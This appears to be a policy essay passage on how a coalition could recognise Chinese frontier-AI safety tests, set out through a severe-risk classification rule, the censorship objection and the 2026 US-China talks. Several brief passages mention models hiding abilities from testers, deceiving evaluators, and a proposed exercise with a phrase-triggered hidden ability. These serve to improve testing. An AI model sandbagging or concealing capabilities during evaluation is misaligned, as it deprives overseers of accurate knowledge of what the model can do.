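Adequacy can also be partial. The decision for Canada covers only organisations subject to its federal law on commercial use of personal data. Japan obtained its decision in 2019 after adding stricter rules for data from the EU, without changing its general law. China could do something similar by keeping its content review and adding a separate test for the few models the coalition is worried about.

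### What product testing offers

Mutual recognition agreements demand less of a foreign legal system. The EU and the United States signed one in 1998 that covers several kinds of product. For radio equipment, it works roughly like this:

1. The EU sets the requirements for radios sold in Europe.
2. The US government designates American laboratories that are competent to test against those requirements.
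3. A laboratory tests an American radio, and the EU accepts the result.
4. If the EU loses confidence in a laboratory, it can challenge the designation.

The same works in reverse for European exports. Neither side has to adopt the other's rules or even approve of them.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has had a related system for chemicals since 1981. If a laboratory follows the agreed methods and quality rules, governments in the system must accept its safety data and may not make the company repeat the test. Each government still makes its own decision about the chemical. A coalition needs something close to this, so that its members could accept a Chinese laboratory's finding about a model without accepting the CAC's decision to let the public use it.

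China already has experience with such arrangements, including an agreement with New Zealand on electrical equipment that dates from 2008, so Chinese officials could hardly argue that testing to another country's requirements is in itself an affront to sovereignty.

These agreements can be slow to take effect, even between allies. The transatlantic agreement also covers inspections of medicine factories, and the US Food and Drug Administration did not finish recognising every EU member state's inspectorate until 2019. The agreement's section on electrical safety never worked properly, largely because the American workplace-safety regulator insisted on its own process for approving laboratories.

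AI testing also has problems that ordinary product testing does not. A model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. Its developer can change it every week, so the version in use may differ from the one tested. Methods for testing AI are also still being developed. A coalition would therefore have to specify how hard testers must try to find out what a model can do, as well as which questions they ask.

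Mutual recognition is the better model for China now because it depends on a laboratory's competence rather than the quality of a whole legal system. The coalition will need the adequacy approach later if China asks members to trust its regulator to find every dangerous model and stop its release.

### A worked rule

The following rule scores tests for five severe risks and nothing else: biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attack, and loss of control. A risk counts as "covered" only if a country's binding rules meet four requirements:

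- Specialists who are independent of the developer test every model above an agreed level of capability for that risk, using a version with few or no safeguards.
- They finish before the developer offers the model to the public or publishes its weights.
- A result above a threshold set in advance blocks the release until the developer has fixed the problem and the model has passed a new test.
- Other members receive the results and the decision.

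| Classification | What the country must do | What it would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Results only | Nothing. Developers or laboratories submit reports on individual models | Acceptance of each sound report, and a contact point for incidents |
| Partial recognition | Cover biological and cyber attack | Members accept its tests for those two risks without repeating them, and its experts help to write new tests |
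| Full recognition | Cover all five risks, including for models used only in-house, and define which changes require a retest | Full membership, including a vote and any trade benefits |

Biological and cyber attack come first because the possible harm from a pathogen is exceptionally large and tests of hacking ability are among the most developed. The two governments have also found some common ground on misuse. GCSP notes that in May, Bessent announced plans for a joint protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

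The rule does not add up points, because a total would repeat the flaw in China's 2025 standard, which lets a model fail every question about terrorism and still pass. A country with excellent cyber tests but no biological ones would stay at "results only", though members could still accept its cyber reports model by model.

Content rules do not affect the classification. China's classification would stay the same if it added forbidden topics to its filing or abolished the content review. A question about nerve agents can count toward the classification, but only if it belongs to a test that meets the four requirements and reports a separate result.

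Under this rule, the coalition would classify China as "results only" today because China's binding rules cover none of the five risks. The United States would get the same classification because its federal tests are voluntary. The EU is the closest to recognition, but it would need an agreement to share test results with other members and would have to close the exception for companies that cannot find an outside tester.

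China could reach partial recognition with four additions:

1. **A separate test for the most capable models.** TC260 could write a standard for biological and cyber attack with its own thresholds, and the CAC could make it compulsory.
2. **Specialist testers.** Shanghai AI Lab already runs demanding tests, so it or a similar body could do the work instead of provincial officials.
3. **Testing before the release of weights.** This probably needs a new rule, because the filing applies to services. In the meantime the CAC could announce that it will not accept a chatbot from any developer that has published untested weights. That would affect most of the leading Chinese companies, which run chatbots as well.
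4. **A formal agreement to share results.** Without one, the confidentiality rules in the Interim Measures would probably stop officials from passing results on.

For full recognition, China would have to test for chemical and nuclear risks and loss of control, test models that companies use only in-house, and define which changes require a new test. The planned safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems could cover much of this. Loss of control would be the hardest to test for, partly because the test has to detect models that deceive their testers.

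### Would recognition endorse censorship?

Critics of any deal could raise the serious objection that a coalition would be calling censorship "safety". Chinese state media could truthfully report that foreign governments had recognised the country's *anquan* assessment, and few readers would learn which part they had recognised. Other governments might then present their own political filters as safety tests. Developers everywhere would also infer that a model's political obedience is part of its safety.

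The objection rules out recognising the whole regime, but it is much weaker against recognising named parts, because the coalition would list a particular test for biological attack and state that it had not assessed anything else. Similarly, a European regulator can accept a foreign laboratory's report on a radio without appearing to approve of what that country's stations broadcast.

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 uses a separate Chinese term for catastrophic AI risks (灾难性风险), which is much narrower than *anquan*. A recognition agreement could also help by using that term in its Chinese text and avoiding *anquan* in the name of the recognised test.

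The severe-risk test would not be fully separate from political review if the CAC put it inside the existing filing. A company would still have to satisfy the political reviewers before launching in China. Because the same officials would handle both, the company might struggle to tell which of their demands were about pathogens. A certificate from a specialist laboratory would separate the two more clearly, and Chinese companies could also use it abroad.

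Some people would want to exclude China because of its censorship, whatever its tests are like. That position is coherent, but a coalition that holds it should state it as a separate condition about freedom of expression and apply it to every applicant. Hiding it inside a testing condition would leave China with no incentive to add tests, since no new test could satisfy the condition.

The coalition cannot ignore Chinese politics in one respect, because it has to know whether a state-backed laboratory is free to report that a leading Chinese model is dangerous. The two Schrems judgments dealt with a similar problem, in which American companies' privacy promises were of limited use because the US government could override them. If Beijing could quietly suppress a bad result, the coalition would have to give less weight to the laboratory's favorable findings.

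### Whose list of risks?

China can object that a condition designed in the West imposes one ranking of risks on everybody. Chinese institutions do rank risks differently. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, gave loss of control a medium-low priority in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment found that version 2.0 of TC260's framework added a discussion of AI's effects on the labour market, including a warning of a significant decline in demand for traditional labour. Neither the European code nor California's SB 53 counts unemployment as a severe risk, which an official in a country with hundreds of millions of workers could reasonably question.

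Many Chinese proposals also favour a different kind of forum. Concordia AI reports that an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China hosts, proposed a framework for frontier AI centred on the United Nations. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, similarly said in Shanghai in July that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (quoted in Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

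The best reply is that the condition deals with harm that crosses borders and leaves each country to rank its domestic risks. If a Chinese model helps somebody make a pathogen, people in Brazil may die of it, whereas a chatbot's account of Chinese history is mostly a problem for people in China. The condition is also a minimum, so China could keep testing for its 31 risks and spend most of its effort on them.

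This reply is good but incomplete, because these five risks aren't the only ones that cross borders. Disinformation does too, as does the loss of access to foreign chips, which TC260 also counts as a risk. The coalition would still have to choose which cross-border risks its condition covers.

Chinese documents weaken the objection, though, because they show that the coalition's concerns are not wholly foreign to China. TC260's guidance covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Concordia AI, the government's white paper on arms control also flagged the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses. Official attention is uneven, however, since the white paper did not address other weapons risks from AI or the use of AI in cyberattacks.

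A sensible coalition would let China help write the tests and propose more risks for the list. It would also start with biological and cyber attacks, where the disagreement is smallest. If China still refused, its complaint about the ranking of risks would seem much less likely to be the real reason for refusing.

The United States has a similar objection, so the two countries with the most capable models both dislike conditions written by others. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). At the Shenzhen summit in November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China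 Safety Coordination*, 2026).

### What China could share

China would not have to hand over any weights for members to learn a lot. A useful report on one model would contain:

- a digital fingerprint of the weights, which is a short code that changes if anybody alters the file;
- the risks tested, the methods and tools, the hours spent and the testers' qualifications;
- a separate result and threshold for each risk;
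- the decision, and any changes that officials required because of a severe risk;
- some sample questions and answers that would not help an attacker.

The laboratory could withhold hazardous biological details, unpatched software flaws and the methods that defeated the model's safeguards. The CAC could also keep its political questions secret, since the coalition has no use for them. GCSP similarly distinguishes evaluations that governments will classify from those that scientists could standardise for open international use.

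The fingerprint works best for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the model can calculate its fingerprint and check that it matches the one in the report. A foreign institute can then repeat the tests on its own computers without asking the Chinese government for permission. UK AISI and CAISI have already tested downloadable Chinese models, so the coalition could start accepting specific results now.

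These tests, however, come after the release. Chinese cooperation would therefore be most valuable for tests before release and for models that companies keep closed. An outsider cannot check a closed model's fingerprint without some access to the developer's computers, so the coalition would have to send an inspector, rely on a Chinese laboratory it had learned to trust, or treat the result as weaker evidence.

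### What joint tests could show

Joint tests are a way to build that trust. Product laboratories regularly measure identical samples to check whether their results match, and AI laboratories could do the same with an old open-weight model. Shanghai AI Lab already uses British testing software, so a first exercise should not be technically difficult. If the Chinese team found that the model could complete 11 steps of a simulated attack and the British team found 17, the teams could compare their tools and work out why.

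In a harder exercise, a third institute could train a small, harmless model to hide one of its abilities unless the prompt contained a certain phrase, then give the model to both teams without telling them about the hidden ability. A team that missed it would need to improve its tests for deception before anyone relied on them. The results would be much better evidence of competence than a laboratory visit or an equipment list.

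Even a very successful exercise could not show whether a company had submitted its most capable model, or what the CAC would do about an alarming result. On the second point, the coalition would want at least one documented case in which Chinese officials delayed a release because of a severe risk. Incident reports would also help. GCSP suggests a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting serious incidents, similar to the window in New York's law on frontier AI.

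The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards envisage outside evaluation bodies and security researchers testing and auditing open models, but it does not report that any of them would be foreign.

### What the talks of 2026 imply

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before December, and AI came up each time. After Trump's visit to China in May, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that they had agreed to establish a dialogue between their governments. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the dialogue promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety.

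The first session took place in September, as part of the two countries' regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold another round by November and to open a channel for AI incidents. They did not define an incident. It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

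On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Regular exchanges could lead to common testing methods, which countries need before they can accept each other's results.

The Shenzhen meeting nine days later was less encouraging on this point. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention testing. Bessent afterwards praised the two countries' agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That agreement is worth having, but neither country needs to test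 commercial models to comply with it.

Beijing is evidently willing to discuss severe risks at the highest level and to set up a channel for emergencies, but nothing in the public record shows it accepting a foreign test as a condition for anything. The dialogue is also poorly suited to reaching an agreement on sharing test results. Such an agreement would need the CAC, which holds the results, but the talks began under trade negotiators and the CAC was apparently not leading them.

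In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire predicts that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. He recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. He may be right about Beijing's motives, but accepting specific test results is still fairly safe because members can repeat the tests on open-weight models without relying on anyone's promises.

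His recommendation would make partial and full recognition harder. China would probably value access to advanced chips more than any other benefit, but Washington is reducing that access. AsiaOne reports that the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Fudan University's account of the May summit mentions a bill in Congress to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment. Suspicion is also strong in China. State media and commentators said that the Trump administration wanted the September talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). A coalition that cannot offer chips would need to offer something else, such as easier access to members' markets for models that pass.

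### The rival organisation

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) gives China an alternative to joining a coalition that other countries set up. Its 29 original signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The founding agreement commits it to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair" (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

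Testing does not seem to be a priority for the World AI Cooperation Organization. In *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, Mchunu (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman said at a November briefing that China would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in the Global South, and welcomed more countries to join. These accounts mention no testing requirement, and most of the members have no frontier developers to test.

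WAICO could still become important for recognition. TC260 names it in its framework as a platform for aligning countries' AI rules and technical standards. If members adopted Chinese standards through WAICO, a coalition could have to classify dozens of countries with the same content review and the same gap on severe risks. A published rule that scores only severe-risk testing would let the coalition give all of them the same answer.

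It may be more promising for a country with ties to both sides to run the joint tests. Singapore is already active in the international network of testing institutes and, according to The Straits Times, is considering an invitation to join the China-led bloc. Chinese and American officials might both find a laboratory in Singapore easier to accept than one in the other's country.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A realistic request for that meeting would be a joint test of one model whose weights are already public. The test would reveal no secrets and commit neither country to recognising the other's rules. If Beijing declined even that, the coalition would have good reason to doubt that partial recognition was achievable.
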